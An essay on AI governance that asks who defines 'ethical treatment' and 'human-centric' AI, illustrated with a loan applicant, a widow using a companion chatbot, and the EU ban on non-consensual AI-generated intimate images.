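# Who should define the ethical treatment of people in AI governance, and how disagreement about values affects enforcement

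## Background: what AI principles promise people and who writes them

AI principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as fairness, privacy or human dignity. Governments, international organisations, companies and campaign groups have published hundreds of them, most since 2016. They commonly promise that AI will treat people ethically, that it will be "human-centric" (meant to serve people) and that someone will be accountable for what it does. These principles don't include a test for compliance, so before anyone can enforce one, somebody has to specify who must do what, what counts as proof of a breach, who decides whether a breach has occurred, and what the consequences are.

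Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application after an AI system gives her a low score. The bank's website promises "ethical treatment" to everyone its AI affects, but that phrase leaves unclear what she can demand and from whom. She could fairly read it as entitling her to the reasons for the refusal, the correction of a wrong entry in her file, or a human review of her application. The bank could just as well read it as a duty to test its software for bias before using it, in which case it may already have kept its promise and owe her nothing more.

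A loan applicant in the European Union has firmer protection from data protection law than from the principles on a bank's website. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, since the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of 2023, a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The applicant may therefore have a claim against the firm that calculated the score, which she has probably never heard of. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had refused after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the customer has a right to an explanation that lets her understand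 and challenge the decision.

An explanation of a decision is worth having, but it is much less than most people would mean by ethical treatment, since a bank can clearly explain an unfair refusal. It remains open what AI principles require when they promise ethical treatment, and who may decide that.

### Whom the promises cover

When a bank's staff use an AI system to help decide on a loan, a promise to "users" covers the staff but not the applicant. At least two other groups also have a stake. One is people whom AI depicts, such as someone whose face appears in a generated image. The other is workers who label pictures and text by hand so that a model can learn from them.

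The best-known international texts are broad enough to cover all four. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, defines "stakeholders" in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to include anyone an AI system affects, even indirectly, and its principles extend to internationally recognised labour rights. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, covers the whole life of a system, from research to disposal, in its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), and asks that no person or community be harmed in any phase. A data labeller could reasonably cite that passage in a complaint, but would have nobody to take the complaint to.

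### Who wrote them

The OECD's AI principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee turned their work into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019. Many of the experts were officials, and the OECD's list of participants includes people from the governments of Poland, Russia and Singapore. The first signatories were the 36 OECD members of the time and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, according to *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (AIhub, 2019). The number has since grown to 38 members and eight others, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026).

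The transparency principle is the closest of the OECD's five principles to the loan case. Under it, those who deploy AI should give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. They should also explain the factors behind a decision "where feasible and useful". The OECD does not specify for whom the explanation must be feasible or who judges whether it is useful.

UNESCO consulted more widely. *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (Computer Weekly) reports that 24 specialists wrote the first draft, and a three-month public consultation followed. Governments then negotiated the text in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records about 300 participants from 102 member states at those sessions. The organisation had 193 members, so about 90 had no one there, though the adopted text addresses all of them. UNESCO acknowledges in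 the preamble that low- and middle-income countries have had too small a part in the debate on AI ethics.

For the loan applicant, UNESCO's text is the better of the two. UNESCO recommends that people be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it. This is nearly a rule, but it has no deadline, judge or penalty. UNESCO recommends only that states apply it "on a voluntary basis", and gives companies ethical guidance. The text lets "individuals or groups" define "quality of life", as long as no definition violates human rights, but it doesn't specify what should happen when an individual and her group disagree.

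Adopting AI principles can require little of a state. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, yet *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (Inter Press Service, 2021) pointed out within days of its adoption that some of the states backing it are known to practise such surveillance. The recommendation has still had practical use. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes a method UNESCO has used to help nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, assess how ready they are to put the principles into practice.

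National AI principles come from several kinds of public bodies. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list texts from France's data protection authority, Finland's ministry of economic affairs and employment, and a committee of Britain's House of Lords. Some governments use such documents to prepare for legislation. Others use them instead of legislation. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, gives the example of the United Kingdom, whose government issued non-binding guidance in 2023 with no AI law in prospect.

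Companies write their own AI principles. In *Focus on the Process*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Ravit Dotan describes a study by Yi Zeng and colleagues that compared principles by type of author. Governments mentioned accountability less than other authors did, and companies mentioned privacy and security less. Zeng's team suspected institutional self-interest, which is a plausible guess. Dotan still wants every organisation to write its own principles, provided that it consults experts and the people affected and publishes its process. This would probably produce better-considered promises, but each organisation would still decide what its own promises mean.

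### Eleven words and many meanings

By 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, at ETH Zurich, had collected 84 documents setting out AI principles and recorded which principles appeared in each. They found eleven recurring principles, but none appeared in every document.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | disclosing the use of AI; publishing source code; explaining in non-technical terms |
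| Justice and fairness | 68 | reducing bias; respecting diversity; a right to appeal; fair access to AI's benefits |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | preventing bodily harm, discrimination or loss of privacy |
| Responsibility | 60 | legal liability; acting with integrity; whistleblowing |
| Privacy | 47 | data protection; data security |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | benefit to customers, to humanity, to "all sentient creatures" |
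| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | withdrawing consent; democratic self-determination; freedom from surveillance |
| Trust | 28 | winning customers' trust; in one document, a warning against too much of it |
| Sustainability | 14 | saving energy; fairer societies |
| Dignity | 13 | no definition, but links to human rights and to avoiding harm |
| Solidarity | 6 | a safety net for workers; sharing AI's benefits |

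People often cite the middle column as evidence of a worldwide consensus, but the right-hand column matters more to the loan applicant. A bank that takes fairness to mean reducing bias runs statistics over thousands of applications and never speaks to her, while a bank that takes it to mean a right to appeal gives her a hearing. Both banks could adopt the same sentence about fairness and truthfully say they follow it.

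The meanings of the principles also varied with the author. On transparency, technical solutions came mostly from the private sector, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations asked for audits. Companies wrote about fairness and bias far more than about discrimination. Jobin and colleagues do not speculate why, but in many countries a person can sue over discrimination, whereas bias is something an engineer can reduce. Even when documents agree on what the principles mean, the principles can conflict. Training a system on more varied data may help it judge the applicant more accurately, but it requires collecting more data about people like her, some of whom would rather keep it private.

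Most of the 84 documents came from rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of them, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Private companies issued 19, more than any other group, and government agencies issued 18.

Later reviews covered more documents but found much the same picture. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) gathered 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Less than 4.5 percent of the documents came from South America, Africa and Oceania combined. The team searched only in languages its members could read, so it must have missed some documents, but those languages included English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, so language cannot fully explain the gap. The gap has since narrowed. Yilma counts nearly a dozen African countries with AI strategies, and the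 African Union has one for the continent.

Corrêa and colleagues also cite an example from an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues, in which two documents use the word "privacy" differently. On their reading, a 2018 Chinese white paper treats privacy as compatible with gathering more data than people have agreed to share, while an Indian discussion paper asks that the public learn enough about data collection to give meaningful consent. Most of the 200 documents are general and non-binding, so they offer little help with such conflicts. A co-author told The Week, in *Challenges in implementing 'normative' AI guidelines, say researchers* (2023), that an organisation has to respect privacy and user rights, but "how you do that is the gray area".

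The number of documents today depends on what one counts. Yilma reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had 173 ethics guidelines in its inventory in January 2024. The OECD's online Policy Navigator covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, but it includes public AI policies of every kind, so its total is not comparable with the 2019 count of 84. The narrower and more recent *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) compares 54 declarations, 45 of them national. Transparency appears in all the European declarations and three quarters of the Asian ones, while accountability appears in all the Asian declarations and 63 percent of the European ones. These percentages are rough, because a single researcher recorded whether each word was on a document's list of principles and the sample was chosen for prominence. They also measure only what is listed,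 and the review notes that fairness could appear in every country's declaration and still have no enforcement mechanism anywhere.

### What a court or regulator can apply

Principles, laws, technical standards and company policies are easy to confuse because they often use the same vocabulary, but they differ in what the loan applicant can do with them.

Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Yilma distinguishes a right, which is the basis of somebody's duty, from a principle, which leaves open who must act and prescribes "highly unspecified actions". Judges use principles when they interpret rights and rules. A person can therefore use a principle to support her argument in court, but she first needs a right or a rule to bring before the judges.

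Only some kinds of law give an individual a legal claim. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations are addressed to governments but do not bind them. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. By March 2026, the EU and 18 countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but none had ratified it, so it was not yet binding. An EU regulation binds private companies as well as states, and individuals can rely on it in ordinary national courts, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain. The GDPR is an EU regulation, as is the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024.

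A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to build, test or document a product, usually written by a specialist standards body. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract requires them to. But in the EU, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law the standard supports, so the committee members who write it help decide what protection the applicant gets.

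A company policy binds the company's own staff only as far as its managers enforce it. Outsiders can use it only where a law makes it enforceable, perhaps because the promise is part of a contract or because a regulator treats it as misleading advertising. A promise of "ethical treatment" is a poor basis for either kind of case because it is very hard to show that anyone has broken it.

Even a law can take years to acquire a definite meaning. *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (Data Protection Report, 2025) describes how the Austrian customer asked for the logic behind her score, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to disclose it. The firm appealed, relying on an exemption for trade secrets. According to *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (SCL, 2025), a court found that the firm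 had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase in the GDPR, over a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The parties then disputed whether the firm had disclosed enough, and a Viennese court asked the EU Court of Justice how much the phrase required. The Court answered in February 2025, although the phrase had applied since May 2018.

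## What "ethical treatment" and "human-centric" mean

"Ethical treatment" is harder to define than "meaningful information", because people who agree on every fact of the loan case can still disagree about how the bank should treat the applicant. "Human-centric" also leaves unclear whether the humans at the centre are individuals, the public or a nation.

### Three readings of ethical treatment

Treating people ethically can mean respecting them as people who make their own choices, protecting their welfare, or honouring their place among other people. Most of us care about all three, and in many cases they lead to the same judgment. For example, a bank that secretly lowers women's scores wrongs those applicants by any of these standards.

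The idea of respect owes most to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for a bank to use its borrowers to earn interest and for them to use the bank to buy houses, as long as each side can understand and accept what the other is doing. Deception and coercion are wrong because they leave the other person no chance to agree. The applicant should therefore know that software scored her and on what grounds, and she should be able to respond. Kant also argued that people have dignity rather than a price, which means that nothing can replace them. So the bank could not excuse misleading her by showing that its other customers gained more than she lost.

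People who put welfare first, as utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham did, judge treatment by how it affects people's lives. On this view, an explanation is valuable to the applicant only if it helps her get a loan or avoid a bad one. Applying the view requires an account of welfare and a position on trade-offs. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as health and friendship that benefit a person whether or not she wants them. On trade-offs, a utilitarian would let large gains to others outweigh the applicant's loss, while someone who wants a minimum level of welfare for each person would not.

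Other philosophers start from the ties between people. Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) prompted an "ethics of care" centred on dependence and responsibility, and Confucian and Ubuntu thinkers have much older accounts of how relationships make a person who she is. On this view, a bank that scores the applicant as an isolated individual misdescribes her. She may belong to a savings club whose members cover each other's missed payments, and a refusal will affect her children too. The danger is that somebody has to decide what her role is. A lender that accepts the role her family has given her might ask for her husband's permission, which insults her as an adult who can sign her own contracts.

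The readings differ most clearly over who may overrule her. Suppose the bank is willing to lend, but its software predicts that the repayments will ruin her. If ethical treatment means respecting her, the bank should warn her and leave the decision to her. If it means protecting her welfare, the bank may have to refuse. If it means taking her relationships seriously, the bank might consult the brother who would have to rescue her, which she could reasonably call a breach of confidence. The bank's staff cannot tell from a promise of ethical treatment which of these to do.

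### Whether the "human" is a person, the public or the nation

A hospital network might train a diagnostic system on its patients' records without asking them, and the system might then catch more cancers and give the country a product to export. The project would be human-centric if "human" means the public or the nation, but probably not if it means each patient.

According to *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence*, the term "human-centric" entered AI policy in the late 2010s with no shared meaning beyond an emphasis on the special status of humans.

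The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018, took a strongly individual view of how people should be treated. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) says that respect for dignity means treating people as moral subjects, rather than merely as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". The group also wanted people to keep "full and effective self-determination" when they deal with AI, in a passage that appears in the *Comparison of AI guidelines* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

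The dignity passage is plainly Kantian, down to the word "merely", and like Kant's formula, it leaves unclear what treating someone as a moral subject requires. Credit-scoring firms, for example, exist to sort and score people. The experts surely did not mean to abolish credit scores, so presumably a firm may score an applicant if it also treats her as a moral subject. That could require an explanation, a hearing or a chance to opt out.

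EU lawmakers then put the term into a market law. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the AI Act is meant to make the internal market work better and encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), AI should be a tool for people "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", which is closer to Bentham than to Kant. A later paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes the expert group's principles of dignity and personal autonomy. The Act defines dozens of terms, but not "human-centric". The European Union's (2026) regulation amending the Act repeats the phrase.

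The Act treats people both as individuals with rights and as customers in a single market, and these roles can conflict. The Act stops member states from restricting AI systems further unless it expressly allows them to, although they keep some room in areas such as labour law. A government that wanted to protect its citizens' dignity more strictly than the Act does might not be allowed to.

*Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019), published by Japan's Cabinet Office in the same spring as the European guidelines, presented dignity as a quality of a whole society, one in which people do not depend too heavily on AI, nobody uses AI to control behaviour for the sake of efficiency, and people have more creative and challenging work. The principles also protect individuals, since AI must not infringe constitutional rights and "diverse people" should be able to pursue their own well-being.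 But they open with national problems that AI should help solve, including a falling birth rate, a labour shortage and rural depopulation. They also tie the balance between using and protecting personal data to the "cultural background and common understanding of society". A hospital patient who objected to a use of her records that most Japanese people accept would therefore have a weaker case than under the European guidelines.

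The AI law that Japan's parliament approved in May 2025 focuses less on the individual. Neither "human-centric" nor "dignity" appears in the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). The law's aims are better lives for citizens and a sound national economy, and its principles include industrial competitiveness and national security. It mentions citizens' "rights and interests" as something that misuse of AI could harm. Citizens also have a loose duty to try to deepen their interest in AI and to cooperate with the government's measures. Japan's Cabinet Office explained in an outline of the law that the country was lagging behind in AI and that many citizens were concerned about the technology. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion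 Act*, describes the law as "innovation-first".

Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters restored dignity that December in its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). The first consideration it lists is "human-centricity", which covers dignity, fundamental rights and the pursuit of happiness, a phrase also found in the article of Japan's constitution that requires respect for people as individuals. Under the guideline, a human should also make the final decision on "the scope and conditions for utilizing AI". The loan applicant might take this as a promise that a person will review her refusal, but a bank could satisfy it by having a manager decide once, in advance, which loans the software handles. These provisions for individuals are voluntary, whereas Japan's AI policy for the economy and the nation is set out in a statute.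 The government also expressly declined to give "a single definition or standard of appropriateness".

Chinese officials usually translate their term as "people-centered". The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, aims to increase "the wellbeing of humanity", on condition that AI developers ensure "social security" (the safety of society) and respect humanity's rights and interests. A China Daily commentary that Asia News Network republished as *AI for good* (2023) likewise took "people-centered" to mean the common well-being of humanity. The Initiative does consider individuals, since it calls for privacy protection and opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. But the equal rights it describes are those of countries, which should all be free to develop AI whatever their social system, and the government promises to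 safeguard the legitimate interests of "various groups". The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, has a similar emphasis, and its signatories hoped that AI would "empower the development of human society".

Chinese policy does make some room for the individual. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them, and the Initiative is about countries because it is a diplomatic proposal to other governments. The hospital patient would still get little from the Initiative itself, because she cannot easily invoke the rights of humanity and the Initiative has no method for resolving a conflict between her privacy and the safety of society.

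### Essentially contested concepts

People never seem to agree on what some words mean. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called these "essentially contested concepts" in a 1956 paper of that name, and gave art, democracy and social justice as examples. He compared them to a sport in which the champions are whichever team plays best, with no points or final match to decide which team that is. Groups of supporters value different styles of play. Each group has real arguments and wins some converts, but no argument can oblige everyone to agree.

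Gallie set out conditions to separate such concepts from merely confused ones. The word must praise something with several valuable parts, which people can rank in different orders, and its meaning must be open to change as circumstances change. "Ethical treatment" clearly meets these conditions. It includes honesty, protection from harm and respect for people's ties to each other, and it now has to cover software that imitates the dead, which was not an issue in 1956. Users must also recognise that other people dispute their use of the word, which philosophers do more often than a bank's marketing department. Finally, the rival users must all accept the authority of an original example, and their competition to follow it best must help to sustain its influence. "Ethical treatment" meets these last conditions poorly, because the most likely original is perhaps the Universal Declaration of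 Human Rights of 1948, and many people who put welfare or community first do not draw their views from it.

"Human-centric" fits Gallie's account even less well. The EU, Japan and China all use terms like it and seldom accuse each other of misusing them, so the term looks more ambiguous than contested.

John Rawls's distinction between a concept and its conceptions, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), suits "ethical treatment" better. He thought people share a concept of justice if they agree that institutions should make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and should strike a proper balance between competing claims. They hold different conceptions of justice if they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. By analogy, the concept of ethical treatment might be that those who build and use AI must do what they owe to the people it affects, even when this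 is inconvenient. Respect, welfare and relationships are then the bases of rival conceptions of what builders and users owe.

Even a concept this thin excludes something. A company that considers its customers' interests only when they affect its profits has no interest in ethical treatment, even on an unusual conception of it. Different cultures may also share ethical concepts. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, suggests that traditions arrive at fairness in different ways: rights-based Western ethics through equity, Confucian thought through social harmony, and Islamic jurisprudence through divine justice. People in all these traditions can still recognise fairness as a question worth addressing together. He concludes that cultures are already creating a common AI ethics, which seems optimistic. His evidence is his own reading of the keywords in a database of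 over 100 sets of principles, and the same keywords could recur even if their meanings had not converged.

The choice between Gallie and Rawls affects how people whose views were rejected will see an enforceable definition. If ethical treatment is essentially contested in Gallie's sense, no reasoning could have shown them that they were wrong, and the regulator has simply chosen for them. Rawls believed that some conceptions were better justified than others. But even if he is right, regulators cannot wait for everyone to be persuaded, so they will have to impose one conception on people who still reject it.

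### The dispute over dignity

Drafters can put off that choice by promising dignity, which hardly anyone opposes. In a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, "Dignity is a useless concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that medical ethics would do better to drop the word, because it either means respect for persons and their autonomy, which those older terms express more clearly, or is just a slogan. One of her examples was the complaint that medical students violate the dignity of the newly dead by practising procedures on their bodies. She thought any real concern must be about something else, such as the relatives' feelings, because a corpse has no autonomy to respect.

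Macklin's proposal works badly for people who have little autonomy left. If nurses mock a man with advanced dementia, they wrong him even if they override no choice of his and he never notices. Macklin could answer that "respect for persons" covers him, but that phrase is no more precise than "dignity".

Courts have also used dignity to decide hard cases. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The judges held that shooting it down would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. Someone who counted only lives could easily have upheld the law, so the concern for dignity affected the ruling.

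The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden made a more limited criticism in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2008. He argued that dignity had served as a placeholder when diplomats drafted the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration. They could agree that people had rights but not why, and the word let each of them supply their own theory. McCrudden did find a common core, that every human being has an intrinsic worth that others must respect. Beyond that core, judges in different countries have interpreted the word very differently.

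Authorities sometimes enforce an idea of dignity that the person concerned rejects. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto a mattress. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on the show because it violated human dignity. Wackenheim argued that dignity consisted in having a job, and took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which rejected it in 2002.

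McCrudden's account fits the AI texts well. The European experts read a theory of individual moral status into "dignity" and the Japanese council read an ideal of society into it, yet both could sign the same declaration in favour of dignity. The word is therefore useful to diplomats but much less useful to someone like Wackenheim, who needs to know whether his dignity protects his choices or limits them.

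### A widow and an imitation of her husband

In a hypothetical case, a woman whose husband died last spring pays a company a monthly fee for a companion AI, a chatbot designed for ongoing personal conversation. It imitates her husband using his old messages and recordings of his voice. She knows that he is dead and that she is talking to software. Every evening the software asks about her day and tells her that he misses her. She is sleeping better than before and seeing her friends less.

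If respect comes first, her understanding matters a great deal. The company doesn't deceive her as long as she knows what she has bought, just as an actor who says "I love you" on stage deceives nobody. Taking the voice away for her own good would be presumptuous. But the company would be using her grief to collect a fee if she came to believe that her husband was somehow there and it let her, or if the voice pleaded with her whenever she tried to cancel. Kant would also have asked whether the widow was deceiving herself, which he thought people have a duty not to do. An imitation that never loses its temper could make it easy to forget what her husband was like.

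The husband may never have agreed to any of this. Kant held that others can wrong a person after his death by damaging his good name. Macklin's reasoning implies that the husband has no autonomy left to violate, and that the concern should be for those who loved him.

Someone concerned with the widow's welfare would ask how she is doing, and ask again in a year, because what helps her through the first months might later keep her from recovering. If she developed dementia and wanted to know where her husband was, they might even favour letting the software answer as though he were alive. The software improves her welfare if welfare means feeling better, but not if it means getting what she wants, because she wants her husband and not an imitation of him.

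Considering her relationships does not settle the matter either. Many Japanese families speak to dead relatives at a household altar, and a widow with that custom may see the software as a continuation of it. Her daughter may find it a mockery of her father. The widow also has company but nobody to look after, because the software never falls ill or needs her help, as a husband would. If the daughter asks the company to switch off the voice against her mother's wishes, people who put respect first will say no at once, while those who put family first will at least want to hear her reasons.

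The general AI texts give the widow little definite protection, although several jurisdictions now have specific rules for companion AI. EU lawmakers banned manipulative AI only where it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A voice that begs her to stay and costs her a few months' fees might therefore be lawful, though Kant would have objected to the manipulation even without such harm. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry ask companies, in *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), not to build AI intended to manipulate emotions, and to take measures against heavy dependence. These guidelines are voluntary, and it is hard to say what would count as manipulation here, since the whole purpose of this product is to change how she feels. A definition that covered every attempt to change feelings would also cover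 a sad film. In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes the manipulation of public opinion, which has little to do with her case.

Under all three readings, the company may not make a dead man's voice beg his widow not to cancel, so a regulator could ban that without choosing between them. It is harder to decide whether the software should occasionally remind her that he is dead. Respect is a reason to remind her, unless she has knowingly asked not to be reminded. Concern for her welfare is a reason only if the reminders do her good, and her family may have its own customs about how to speak to the dead. Anyone who writes a rule on reminders will have to decide which of these considerations comes first.

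## How a principle becomes an enforceable rule

Suppose a regulator decides that companies selling AI imitations of dead people must periodically remind customers that they are talking to software. The regulator still has six choices to make. The first is who must comply, which could be the company selling the imitation or the developer of the underlying model. The regulator must also specify the required conduct, perhaps a spoken reminder or a line of text on the screen, and set a threshold for how often it must happen, such as once a week. Deciding what counts as evidence is awkward because the best evidence is a log of a customer's private conversations. Finally, the regulator must appoint an enforcer and choose a remedy, such as a fine, a refund or an order to withdraw the product.

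If the regulator doesn't specify what evidence the company must provide, the company can claim it sent the reminders. If she doesn't name an enforcer, the widow has a text to cite but nobody to complain to, like the data labeller with UNESCO's recommendation. The regulator doesn't have to be equally exact about everything, though. She could require a reminder once a week or "as often as is reasonable", a choice legal theorists have written a good deal about.

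### Rules, standards and open texture

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from legal standards (which are different from technical standards) by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour. A judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the roads and pick a number, but a standard takes more work to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would think. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is common and uniform, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

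By this test, rules suit credit scoring. A scoring system makes the same kind of decision millions of times, so writing a rule takes almost no effort per decision. Companion AI is a harder case because a rule written for this year's products may fit next year's badly. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to learn what the law requires, and so to obey it, when it is easy to find out. For example, a small lender with no lawyers can follow a numerical limit more easily than it can interpret "fairness".

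Even a precise rule needs interpretation. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the "open texture" of law. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they have not decided what they want in the ones they missed. Whoever banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet but never considered how much of it to give up for a child's enjoyment. An official has to make that choice when the toy car turns up, and people with different values will make it differently.

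### Specification

In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that people turn principles into something they can act on by specifying them. Deducing an answer from a principle seldom works, because principles are general and conflict with each other. Weighing principles against each other by intuition produces an answer, but gives other people no reasoning to check. Specifying a norm means narrowing it by stating who must follow it, and when, where and how. For example, "respect applicants' privacy" might become "do not use an applicant's medical records to set her interest rate unless she offers them". The narrower norm must remain a version of the original, so that following it is a way of following the original. It must also fit with the other norms that the person specifying it accepts on reflection.

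That last test is useful to one person or to a group that already agrees on most things. But a committee that puts respect first and one that puts family first could each specify "dignity" in a way that fits its other beliefs perfectly. Richardson's method would help both committees be consistent and show their reasons, but a government could not use it to decide which one to appoint.

### From dignity to a ban on intimate images

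A recent EU ban can be traced from its underlying principle to its penalty. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act after users of the chatbot Grok had made thousands of nude images of people. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that AI systems that make intimate images without consent threaten the victims' dignity, autonomy and private life. The ban itself, which has applied since 2 December 2026, does not use the word "dignity".

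The table lists the lawmakers' answers for each of the six elements. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), is the source for the maximum fine, and Euronews (2026) is the source for the power to remove products.

| Element | What the EU chose |
|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it |
| Conduct | Generating realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent; generating child sexual abuse material |
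| Threshold | For a provider, the system exists to make such material, or foreseeably makes it and lacks adequate safeguards; for a deployer, making such material is the purpose of the use |
| Evidence | The system's design, training, capabilities and features; its safeguards; reports of misuse |
| Enforcer | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms |
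| Remedy | A fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market |

The lawmakers chose one conception of dignity when they made consent decisive for adults. If a woman agrees to a nude image of herself, the ban doesn't let her family or anyone else overrule her, even if they find the image degrading. The French authorities overruled Manuel Wackenheim on that ground. The ban also leaves out some insults to dignity, such as a cruel sexual cartoon of a politician, because it covers only realistic depictions. The preamble cites this limit as one reason why the ban does not restrict free expression too much.

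A provider can break the law by selling a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material, such as an app advertised as able to undress people in photographs. A provider whose app makes nude images of consenting people needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

The second way concerns general image generators, which were not built for this purpose. The authority must show both that the forbidden output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes and that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) summarizes the rule in a way that could suggest missing safeguards are enough. If they were, even the developer of a weather model would need a nudity filter.

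Campaigners had asked for roughly this structure. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that no developer can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard, so only providers and deployers without adequate safeguards should be liable. They also wanted apps to ask for consent before editing any picture of a real person, except in art and satire, but the lawmakers did not go that far.

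A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system with the aim of making the forbidden material. A business that makes holiday cards with a poorly safeguarded generator does not break the law, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. Someone who bypasses a generator's strong safeguards to make a nude image of a colleague does, although the provider may have done nothing wrong. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph may fall outside the ban. The classmate would then have to rely on criminal law or on a claim under national law. The ban leaves such claims intact but adds no compensation, and fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget.

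### What "reasonable" leaves open

The preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. But the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which sounds stricter. A preamble can help judges interpret an article but cannot override it.

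If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts and users make a million attempts in a year, a thousand images get through. The provider's engineers may truthfully say that no competitor does better, while the people in those images could reasonably deny that the filter is reliable. An official deciding between them has to judge how much harm a useful product may cause, which is the kind of question that Hart thought lawmakers leave undecided. Tying adequacy to the state of the art also lets the industry influence the standard it has to meet, because a safeguard that no company has developed is not part of the state of the art.

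Whether an image is evidence of a breach may also depend on how the provider releases its system. A company that runs a generator on its own website can watch for misuse and block it, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot. The lawmakers say in the preamble that corrective measures should take the release strategy into account.

Even the words that look precise leave some cases unsettled. The ban protects an "identifiable natural person" who has not consented, but the lawmakers did not specify whether that includes the dead. If the company in the widow's case let customers make intimate pictures of their late husbands, a regulator could argue that a dead man can never consent, so the pictures are always illegal. The company could reply that a natural person is a living one, as EU data protection law assumes.

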